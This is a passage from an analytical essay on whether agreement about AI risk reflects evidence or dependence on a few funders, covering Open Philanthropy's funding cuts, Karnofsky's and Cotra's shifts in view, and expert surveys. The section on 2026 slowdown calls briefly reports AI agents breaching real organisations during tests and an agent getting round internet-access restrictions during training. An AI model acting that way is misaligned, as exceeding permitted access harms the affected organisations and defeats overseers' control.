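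Neither organisation published a list of the areas. In the discussion of Open Philanthropy's announcement, one participant named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and *digital minds*, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and thought gene editing might be another. Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to enter digital minds, so much of what that field lost was future funding. Most of AI strategy was unaffected, but a later update indicates that Good Ventures had also been unwilling to fund some right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future.

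Berger apologised to the grantees for "the negative surprise" and for not anticipating it better. He also called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

Moskovitz gave his reasons in the comments, and objected that readers who kept summarising them as fear of bad publicity were being too narrow. He said each unusual cause also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He was not convinced that helping insects deserved money ahead of helping chickens, cows or pigs. He thought work on digital minds might lead the public to think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on people, although he did not consider the work worthless. He also felt responsible for what his money paid for, and no longer wanted to discover that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed.

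Some readers suggested that Moskovitz give a large endowment to an independent grantmaker, which could fund strange ideas without involving him. He had once proposed this himself, but colleagues told him that critics would still hold him responsible, and he came to agree. People in San Francisco had blamed him for backing a controversial district attorney because of a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that supported the attorney years later.

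Open Philanthropy's staff do not seem to have changed their minds along with their funder. Berger named digital minds in the announcement and asked anyone who might fund it to get in touch. Moskovitz said that many people at the organisation disagreed with him. An anonymous commenter with contacts there suspected that some of its leaders also wanted to drop the areas, which would make the disagreement smaller than it looked. Still, people whose salaries depended on Good Ventures were publicly looking for other funders for work it had turned down.

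They could no longer fund the work themselves, though. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, expected that staff would be unable to make many of the grants they considered most valuable. Berger thought "non-trivial" fairly described the change and that "huge" was a matter of judgement. Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's account of what people felt, that his decisions had had a chilling effect, but said he had not intended it.

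### How a small cut can empty a niche

Open Philanthropy gave away more than $750 million in 2023, so 5% of a year's giving would have been about $38 million. Much less than that, spread over several small fields, can be most of each field's funding. Suppose a research area receives $4 million a year, $3 million of it from Good Ventures. That $3 million is 0.4% of the 2023 total but three-quarters of the area's funding. If Good Ventures withdrew, the other donors would have to give four times as much as before to make up the loss.

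If the main donor left an area, the remaining donors would also receive requests from all its grantees at once, so each grantee would face more competition than if it had been dropped alone. One commenter compared this to mass layoffs, for which American law requires longer notice than for a single dismissal because so many people start looking for similar work in the same place.

### Digital minds and Lightcone since 2024

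Good Ventures changed its position on digital minds after about sixteen months. In October 2025 Berger reported that it was open to funding the subject again, and would consider right-of-centre AI policy and a few other small areas case by case. By November 2026 several other funders were interested too. Manifund lists AI welfare among the priorities of Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit. It also reports that Longview has had a private fund for digital minds, though the fund has no working page. EA Funds says the new Transformative AI Fund will consider the subject but expects to give it only a small minority of grants.

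Interest in digital minds survived the loss of its most likely large donor, which is some evidence that people had reasons other than money for being interested. But rapid progress in AI also made the question seem more urgent over the same two years, and we can't know how much research would have happened if Good Ventures had agreed to fund it in 2024.

Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong. Habryka said this was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a system through which donors could distribute money without Open Philanthropy. Even after losing this funding, he told Moskovitz in the 2024 discussion that he thought the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was bad for the world.

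In July 2026 Habryka launched a successor, Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz was among its first funders. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several donors want to support the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Donors can therefore back the process while giving no weight to an evaluator they distrust, which may help explain why Moskovitz returned. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Habryka argues that most philanthropists fail to give away their money, and that few foundations attract the best evaluators.

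Moskovitz also joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round that year, though in 2024 he had been reluctant to pay for other people's choices. The two gifts do not restore everything he cut, and donors still worry about what their grantees say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to public statements the recipient had made.

### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

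The Long-Term Future Fund still had money when it closed in August 2026. Its managers stepped back because they had other work that they thought would do more good, according to the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund started in 2017, but many did by 2026. About $2.8 million of the fund's balance was to go to existing applicants and long-term projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team.

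The manager who wrote the announcement also described how the charity that housed the fund, the Centre for Effective Altruism, influenced his choices in a way that had little to do with donors. Many of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals, companies or advocacy, and were legally awkward for the charity. Over time, he noticed that he was adjusting what he would consider to suit it. He thought the charity's caution was reasonable, but it narrowed the range of projects that one of the field's oldest independent funds would support.

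The old fund's closure may also leave applicants with fewer independent chances. Some of its managers now evaluate projects for Lightcone Commons, as does the head of the Transformative AI Fund, and Lightcone Commons has imported almost all the old fund's applications where the applicants allowed it. These evaluators may therefore reassess people they rejected elsewhere.

### ChatGPT and the missing comparison

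OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed. Anyone who became more worried about AI in 2023 might have been responding to ChatGPT, which also affected where the money went. In February 2023, when Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety, Moskovitz welcomed the change "as AI heats up" in a comment on *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023). Open Philanthropy then expanded its work on catastrophic risks. Comparing the field's opinions before and after the collapse therefore can't separate the effect of losing one of its main funders from the effect of ChatGPT, the strongest public argument the field had ever had.

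Biosecurity would make a useful comparison because the Future Fund had committed about $30 million to it by June 2022, more than to AI, and ChatGPT affected it much less. If biosecurity researchers abandoned their priorities after the collapse and AI researchers didn't, that would suggest ChatGPT had hidden some of the effect of losing money.

A better comparison would be among the Future Fund's AI grantees, some of whom had been paid by 10 November while others had only a promise. Who had been paid probably depended more on paperwork than on opinions, and both groups saw ChatGPT released. Suppose 70% of each group had thought an AI takeover was a serious danger before the collapse, and that two years later the figure was 80% among those who had been paid and 65% among those who hadn't. The 15-point gap would be a fair estimate of how losing the grant affected people's beliefs, if the study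 included those who had left the field. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, although the bankruptcy estate's list of donations would identify many of the people who were paid.

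## What happened when leading figures changed their minds

When an admired thinker abandons a view, outsiders get another chance to tell whether others held it out of conviction or deference. If those people quickly follow her, and nothing else has happened to persuade them, they were probably deferring. If they had already changed their minds, adopt a different view from her new one, or keep the old one, they probably weren't deferring, at least not to her.

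But leaders usually change their minds because of new evidence, which their followers can see too. Imagine that a company releases a strikingly good AI model in May, a famous forecaster brings her predicted date forward by ten years in June, and six of her ten closest readers do the same in July. They may have copied her or reacted to the model. To estimate her influence, we can compare them with ten forecasters who tried the same model but don't read her. If five of those ten also moved their dates, her example explains about one of the six changes, but if only one did, it explains about five. Publication dates can also mislead, because people often tell friends about a change of mind months before publishing it, so a follower can appear to have moved first.

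People also react to things they already expected. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith recalls that he had long believed language models would improve fast, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the latest ones. He argues that a consistent reasoner cannot expect to become much more worried later. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% should think it less than 50% likely that she will ever reach 2%, and less than 10% likely that she will ever reach 10%. Within those limits, worry can still rise predictably. Someone who gives powerful AI a 60% chance of arriving, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it does, starts at 6%. She will be at 10% when it arrives, even if she has learned nothing about how dangerous it is. So a whole group may become more worried after an impressive release without its members copying a leader or learning much.

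### Karnofsky's reversal, 2012 to 2016

Karnofsky's change of mind mattered most to the field's funding. He had heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he said that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was not a strong opportunity for donors, but that he was open to changing his mind in either direction. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that the institute's claims were wrong and poorly argued, and that its work might even make a catastrophe more likely. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour.

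Karnofsky's main technical objection was that MIRI assumed future AI systems would be "agents", which pursue goals of their own, when they might be "tools", which work out answers for people to use. But he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he had felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, and that his doubts had rested heavily on the fact that nobody with relevant expertise endorsed them. His early scepticism was partly deference to these experts, who he assumed had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them.

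He changed his mind in stages:

- *2013.* He moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid of looking unserious, without having concrete reasons to dismiss the risk.
- *June 2014.* He wrote that his best guess was that the field had neglected a reasonable opportunity to help, and that he hoped to make AI risk a priority.
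- *Later in 2014.* Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, found its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, the critics' arguments seemed weak to him, and no AI researcher he saw used his distinction between tools and agents.
- *Early 2015.* A conference on AI risk convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist.
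- *2015 and 2016.* Open Philanthropy began funding the area. Karnofsky also came to expect transformative AI sooner, and in 2016 he argued publicly that AI risk was an outstanding cause for philanthropy.

MIRI's argument had changed little between 2012 and 2014. Karnofsky had mostly learned that no established field had examined the question and rejected it. That is a good reason to stop treating experts' silence as a refutation, but it does not show that the argument is right. He also gave some technical reasons. For example, progress in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

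Karnofsky's new view also rested partly on trust. He had come to think better of the effective altruism community, which made him more inclined to believe that its arguments were carefully reasoned. The technical advisers he spoke to most about AI were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quotes Karnofsky's 2016 warning that the three were fairly junior and unrepresentative, and that he risked relying on them too heavily.

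Karnofsky, the central figure in this case, changed his mind after Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell had reached the same conclusion and Elon Musk had donated to the cause. He worried that whatever had convinced him might have convinced other donors too, so that the area no longer needed his money.

It is much harder to tell who changed their minds because Karnofsky did. Most of the field's members arrived after Open Philanthropy had started paying for the work, and they may have come because of the salaries, the progress of AI or his example. It would be more useful to ask the people who had praised his criticism in 2012 when they changed their minds. Any who did so in 2014 were probably responding to *Superintelligence*, as he was, while any who waited until he published his reasons in 2016 were more likely to be following him.

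### Cotra and Carlsmith in 2022

*Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) recorded Cotra's new forecast, which began to circulate on 3 August 2022. She had also raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her odds rose from about 0.18 to 0.54, so she was treating everything she had seen and thought since 2020 as three times as likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2036 as if it wouldn't.

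Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The most important was that she had set the bar too high by picturing a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because faster research would soon produce the rest. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. And deep learning had kept improving with scale over the two years, when it might have stalled.

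Other forecasters had changed their estimates before Cotra did. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) discusses a sharp drop in Metaculus' forecast that April. The forecast date had been 2032 in August 2020 and had risen as high as 2047 by October 2021, while Cotra's published median stayed at about 2050. In another Metaculus question, *As of July 1 2022 when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), 81 people predicted what date the site's best forecasters would give. The answer turned out to be June 2030, earlier than their median guess of May 2035.

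Not everyone's views shifted afterwards. In a forecasting tournament that ran until October 2022, the median date for advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| Date in 2022 | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April | Metaculus users | AGI six years sooner than before |
| May | Carlsmith | Risk of catastrophe by 2070 up from about 5% to over 10% |
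| 1 July | Metaculus's top forecasters | AGI in June 2030 |
| 3 August | Cotra | Transformative AI in about 2040, previously about 2050 |
| 31 October | Superforecasters | Advanced AI in 2060 |
| 30 November | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

These groups were forecasting somewhat different things. The commenter Ryan Carey pointed out that the Metaculus question in April required one system to do four tasks that AI had almost mastered already, which is much less than automating all human work. Differences in definition explain part of the thirty-year gap between the top forecasters and the superforecasters, but not why Metaculus moved before Cotra. Metaculus users can't have been copying her update, because she had not yet published it.

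Cotra may have been following the people around her when she moved her AI timelines earlier. She thanked Carl Shulman, Christiano and Kokotajlo for several of the ideas that moved her, and noticed that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong since 2020. Most of her social circle felt sure that AI was coming soon. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although she thought nearly everyone outside her circle would have called them too early. She guessed that she might have ended up near the median of the people she spent most time with. But she also saw a pressure to change her forecast less, since a large change would make the earlier one look worse.

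Her explanation is still better evidence than a bare change of date, because outsiders can check whether she had the price of computing wrong in 2020, whoever pointed it out to her. They can't tell, though, whether she would have looked for that mistake if her friends had thought her dates too early.

A similar scare about timelines in 2017 had shifted people's views less. According to a participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a couple of leading safety researchers began arguing that transformative systems might be five years away. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, settled on ten to twenty years. DeepMind's victories at the board game Go had alarmed people at about the same time, so some of those with longer estimates may have been reacting to the same evidence as the two researchers but found it less alarming.

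Carlsmith's change is harder to interpret because he gave no reason for it. In May 2022 he added a note to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) saying only that his estimate had risen from 5% to above 10%. Even if he had become certain that the relevant systems would be possible by 2070, that alone would have raised his total only to about 8%. If he kept the same six steps, he wasn't just adjusting his figure to fit a colleague's new dates. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one other step, such as how hard alignment is or whether people would correct early failures in time.

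The views of Open Philanthropy's staff did move closer together that year. In late 2022 Karnofsky, the organisation's co-founder, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Carlsmith's original estimate, from a report that Open Philanthropy had published eighteen months earlier, was roughly outside that range. Carlsmith had publicly changed his estimate first, but the two worked at the same organisation and Karnofsky may have held his view for some time before publishing it.

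Both changes also came before ChatGPT's release. Yudkowsky counts only opinions from before then because he thinks people could afterwards adopt shorter timelines without losing status. By August 2022, Cotra's median was eighteen years away, well under the thirty years he complains of, though this doesn't show which views determined the grants.

### MIRI's turn to advocacy

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put communications and policy work ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected that research to succeed in time. It now wanted governments to halt the development of advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to the public in a book published in September 2025.

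If the field mainly deferred to Yudkowsky, many organisations should have taken up his new strategy, but most funded ones did not. The programme that Berger and Oehlsen describe for Open Philanthropy includes work to raise public awareness, but not a halt. Two months after the book appeared, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has no single unifying argument but does have Yudkowsky as its central figure. They were replying to critics who say their work will destroy the world, so they had a reason to tie those critics to his most extreme claims.

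Muehlhauser shared much of Yudkowsky's pessimism but did not follow him. He was already close to Yudkowsky on the danger before MIRI's turn, so the turn gave him little reason to change his mind about it, and he continued to work on policy in other ways. In the post where he described his long-standing pessimism, written under the username lukeprog, he distinguished Yudkowsky's message, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, from the milder version common among effective altruists, that the danger is worryingly high but hard to predict. Yudkowsky suspects that people choose the milder version largely because of what they can say "in polite company".

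This is good evidence that most of the field does not defer to Yudkowsky about strategy, but weaker evidence that it decides for itself. The organisations that kept their strategy were also still in agreement with Open Philanthropy, their largest funder, so they could have been deferring to it instead. Groups with other funders are more informative. Some of those that Tallinn funds did campaign to slow or restrict AI, though they may have sought his funding because he already agreed with them.

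### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo became one of the best-known forecasters in the field after *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. By April 2026 he had brought forward his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI system that could take over a company's programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he and his colleagues Lifland and Halstead calculated that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every four to four and a half months.

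Metaculus users moved the other way on their easier question, about "weakly general" AI. Their median was April 2027 in August 2025 and August 2028 in July 2026, sixteen months later. But on the harder question, about the first general AI system, they moved in the same direction as Kokotajlo:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| March 2023 | mid-2025 | about 2033 |
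| June 2025 | February 2027 | July 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The March 2023 figures come from Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. The forecast then put weakly general AI a little over two years away, and it still did in July 2026. The forecast date may have slipped more because of the question's exact requirements than because of AI itself, since somebody has to run the specified tests before the question can resolve.

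Metaculus users probably weren't copying Kokotajlo, because their forecast date for the easier question moved later by sixteen months while his date moved earlier. He may have influenced their date for the harder question, which moved earlier by nine months, about half as far as his did, but the same news about AI progress could have caused both changes.

Kokotajlo's colleagues didn't simply follow him either. One contributor to the *AI 2027* timelines model published his medians for AGI as he revised them. He moved from 2032 to 2031 in April 2025, after the model gave early dates for a superhuman coder, and then to 2033 in July, after the team corrected the model. When the scenario came out, anyone who took 2027 from its title would have had an earlier date than this contributor did. A team member has since explained that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year, and that nobody had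 confidently predicted it.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said he had disliked the title *AI 2027* because it sacrificed credibility for a short-term gain, but had not bothered to object. A member of the team replied that they had interviewed him for advice early on and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. They would apparently have deferred to him on how to present their forecast, even though they had worked out the forecast themselves.

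### The calls to slow down in 2026

In the summer of 2026 several AI systems broke into real organisations during tests, and more people began to call for slower development. The order of events was as follows:

- *16 July.* Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, which OpenAI traced to its own agents four days later.
- *28 July.* Employees of AI companies called for a slowdown in a public letter.
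- *30 July.* Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.
- *18 August.* OpenAI said that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios.
- *9 September.* OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters.
- *12 September.* Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed his call.
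- *14 September.* By this date President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, according to Axios.
- *15 September.* Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, as ETV Bharat reported.

The employees signed 46 days before Amodei's essay appeared, so they were not following it. They may have been following Anthropic's call in June for an option to pause. But they had also just learned of the attack on Hugging Face, and it is hard to tell from a signature which of these influenced each person.

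OpenAI had already paused training and asked for regulation before Altman endorsed the essay, so he didn't need Amodei to tell him that something was wrong, though the essay and his reply alone would suggest deference. He did follow Amodei on one point. Amodei had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and had committed Anthropic to doing so on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Even this might be competition more than persuasion, since neither company would want to look less careful than the other.

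Musk and Hassabis had also taken positions years earlier. Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause. Berger and Oehlsen note that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei have all said that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe should be a global priority. Their agreement in September 2026 therefore adds little to what outsiders already knew about their views on the danger. It is better evidence of their willingness to support a slower pace in public, although a statement of support requires much less sacrifice than a pause.

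Zuckerberg and Trump had heard about the same incidents and drew a different conclusion, so knowing about the incidents was not enough to make everyone agree. Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, so he didn't dismiss the danger, but he seems to have thought that each company could make such decisions for itself. Commercial and political interests could explain either position. A company near the front loses less from a slowdown that also binds its rivals, and a president who wants his country to lead in AI has reason to resist one.

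Later that month OpenAI paused much more of its work. According to the Press Trust of India, it cited an agent that had got round restrictions on internet access during training on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI had also paused training in August, after the attack on Hugging Face and before Amodei published his essay, so the second pause isn't evidence that it was following him, though the essay may have made the decision easier.

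## Tests that separate earned agreement from monoculture

Outsiders can rarely find out who persuaded whom, so they need signs of earned agreement that they can check without knowing each expert's private reasons. Philosophers of science have proposed some, because judges and officials have the same problem with every expert field.

Scientists may agree because they share knowledge, or because they share an ideology, an interest or an employer. Aviezer Tucker's *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003) argues that shared knowledge tends to be a much better explanation than its rivals when the agreement is "uncoerced, uniquely heterogeneous and large". Soviet biologists' support for Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation fails the first condition, because the state could send those who rejected it to the Gulag. A group is *uniquely heterogeneous* if its members have nothing in common,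 apart from that knowledge, that would explain why they agree. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment, in which the patients who recover should share only the drug. The group must also be large, because small groups "can never be sufficiently heterogeneous to exclude hidden biases" (quoted in Vridar's *how to recognize a trustworthy consensus*, 2025).

Ten years later the philosopher Boaz Miller replied in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that a large and varied group can still go wrong for several reasons at once. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would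 have from one course of antibiotics. Nobody coerced any of these groups, and no single interest united them. In 1984 Barry Marshall, trying to overturn the consensus, infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work on the bacteria.

Miller also shows how little it takes to produce near-unanimity. If each of a hundred people is 95% likely to accept a claim, for whatever reason, the chance that all of them do is only 0.6%, but the chance that at least ninety do is about 99%. He therefore asks for three things, each of which a field can have to a greater or lesser degree:

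- *Social calibration*: people use the same basic terms and standards of evidence.
- *Apparent consilience of evidence*: varied kinds of evidence seem to agree, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence that doesn't.
- *Social diversity*: the people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

The scientific consensus on human-caused climate change passes these tests. Miller's later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, describes how the historian Naomi Oreskes classified the abstracts of papers on the subject and found none that took the sceptics' side. Oreskes also argued that the theory had made successful predictions, survived attempts to refute it and drawn support from different types of evidence. The scientists who accept it work in many disciplines and for governments with opposing economic interests.

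Miller illustrates failure with an imaginary case in which studies of several kinds all find that breathing other people's smoke doesn't cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies helped pay for every one of them. The evidence is varied, but it may all point the same way because of the companies. Another philosopher, Jacob Stegenga, thinks that rigorous methods for weighing evidence can guard against this without requiring social diversity. That may be true in medicine, where researchers have such methods, but AI strategists have no agreed way to combine a forecast, an experiment and an argument, so outsiders have more reason to look at who is combining them.

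### Five questions and what each answer would suggest

| Question | If the agreement is earned | If the field is a monoculture |
|---|---|---|
| Did the view come before the funding? | People held it when it paid them little or nothing | It spread after a major funder adopted it |
| Do people with other funders, training and interests reach it? | Many do | Agreement drops sharply outside the circle |
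| Do separate lines of evidence support it? | Different methods give similar answers | Most arguments lead back to a few reports |
| Did people use it to make predictions that could have failed? | They have a record of successes and admit the misses | They explain events only afterwards |
| Do informed critics move when they study it? | Critics become less opposed, wherever they work | Only people who join the circle come round |

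No single test can settle whether agreement was earned. A view that existed before the funding can still have spread within one small group of founders. A view can also emerge after the funding because the money paid for good experiments, as happened in malaria research.

The five tests also overlap, so the civil servant can't count them as five separate pieces of evidence. She can use them to judge only how the agreement arose, and the agreed view could be right even if it came from a monoculture.

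The first test is whether people who seem to agree mean the same thing. At a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, governments signed a document on population that left terms such as "women's empowerment" open to different readings, which allowed them to act as if they agreed. Experts can also hide disagreement on purpose. In 1956 leading American geneticists published a joint report on atomic radiation that masked major disputes about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would take over the subject and partly because they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty. AI strategists who want a law passed have a similar reason to present a united front, so their separate answers to a survey are better evidence of agreement than their signatures on a joint statement.

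### What machine-learning researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group within AI strategy, runs the largest repeated survey of people who mostly work outside that field. It asks authors at leading machine-learning conferences and journals when AI will reach various milestones and how badly things could go. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the fourth round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies.

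Respondents gave a median chance of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 people put the chance at 10% or more. That is about 760 published researchers, regardless of what those who ignored the invitation think.

Their dates depend heavily on the question:

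| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even chance that every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two questions sound almost equivalent, but in the latest round the answer to the first was 2042 and the answer to the second was 2098. Differences in definition and wording may explain part of this 56-year gap, but AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large. Anyone who quotes only one date is choosing a conclusion. However, both dates have moved earlier in each round since 2022. In 2016 the answer to the first question was 2061.

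Critics suspect that worried people are more likely to reply to AI Impacts' surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds with details from the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. AI Impacts also looked at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is a crude check, because people favor round numbers, so two groups with rather different views can have the same median. Still, people with almost no interest in the subject probably didn't reply in order to raise the alarm.

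The concern also extends to optimists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. So about a third of all respondents were both hopeful and worried, which one would not expect from people repeating a movement's message.

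### What forecasters and other experts say

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, used a 2022 tournament to test whether argument brings the two sides together. Over several months, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various catastrophic risks made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century as near 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. The debate hardly moved either group. Many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, so the superforecasters are the better outside check, though they badly underestimated how much companies would spend on training AI.

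The institute followed this with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for events that would change their minds. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. They disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would transform the world and how soon things could go wrong, and nothing they could check by 2030 was likely to narrow the gap much.

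These results are equally hard to reconcile with the view that the evidence compels well-informed people to worry and the view that the worried were repeating slogans. The second view is hard to hold because the worried kept most of their concern after eight weeks of good objections.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts about AGI from the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. The panel answered the questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute set a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, a 50% chance of it by 2050. Multiplying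 the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

Some of the panel's questions ask what fellow panellists will say, so the answers are harder to interpret and a poor substitute for independent impressions. A panellist who expects AGI late but thinks her colleagues are easily impressed should give an early date. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* record a correction to one such result. The institute had reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. After a critic called titotal objected, it explained that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that such progress had happened.

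For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 answers, two-thirds of them from academics. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. He concludes that explaining the basic concepts better might help. But both explanations in the table predict this correlation. People who learn the arguments may find them convincing, or people who are already worried may go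 and learn the vocabulary. Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. This is a sound way to measure persuasion, but reading a brief text is very different from studying the question.

On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, and the academics averaged 3.27. So agreement with the safety researchers' view drops sharply outside their circle. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and most had been through the Cambridge fellowship Field was affiliated with.

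### How far it matters who paid

Open Philanthropy has funded both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, and Field worked within one of AI strategy's own training programmes. Therefore, none of this outside evidence is fully independent of the people whose views it is supposed to check.

A funder could influence a survey through the questions, the list of people invited or the decision to publish, but it has much less influence over the answers of 1,580 researchers whose work it mostly doesn't pay for. AI Impacts argues that it has little reason to please funders because surveys like this have been easy to fund, but they may be easy to fund because funders like the results. The survey's design is a better defence. AI Impacts invited every author it could reach from six publication venues and paid respondents $50 whatever they answered. Alongside the 2042 date, it published the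 2098 one, which someone trying to make AI sound imminent would have left out.

Respondents can share errors without sharing a funder. Most of them have seen the same chatbots and read the same news, and their predicted dates shifted most between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

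Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews carried out in October 2026. Two-thirds said that AGI, defined more loosely than in the institute's definition, already existed or would arrive within five years. Yet 52% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% gave both answers. Almost two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, but it suggests that the concern doesn't appear only in AI Impacts' surveys.

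The other is a study by two groups at MIT, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a bad financial crash could cost that much without threatening anyone's survival.

### Three claims

The claims about danger, dates and strategy do not do equally well.

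| Test | AI could be catastrophic | Transformative AI is likely within about two decades | Evaluations and compute-based rules are the best levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came before the funding | Yes, by about ten years | Partly; Open Philanthropy paid for the best-known forecasts | The ideas did, but most of the detailed work did not |
| Reached by outsiders | Yes as a serious possibility, no as a high probability | Depends on the definition | Some governments adopted them; little evidence that outsiders rank them first |
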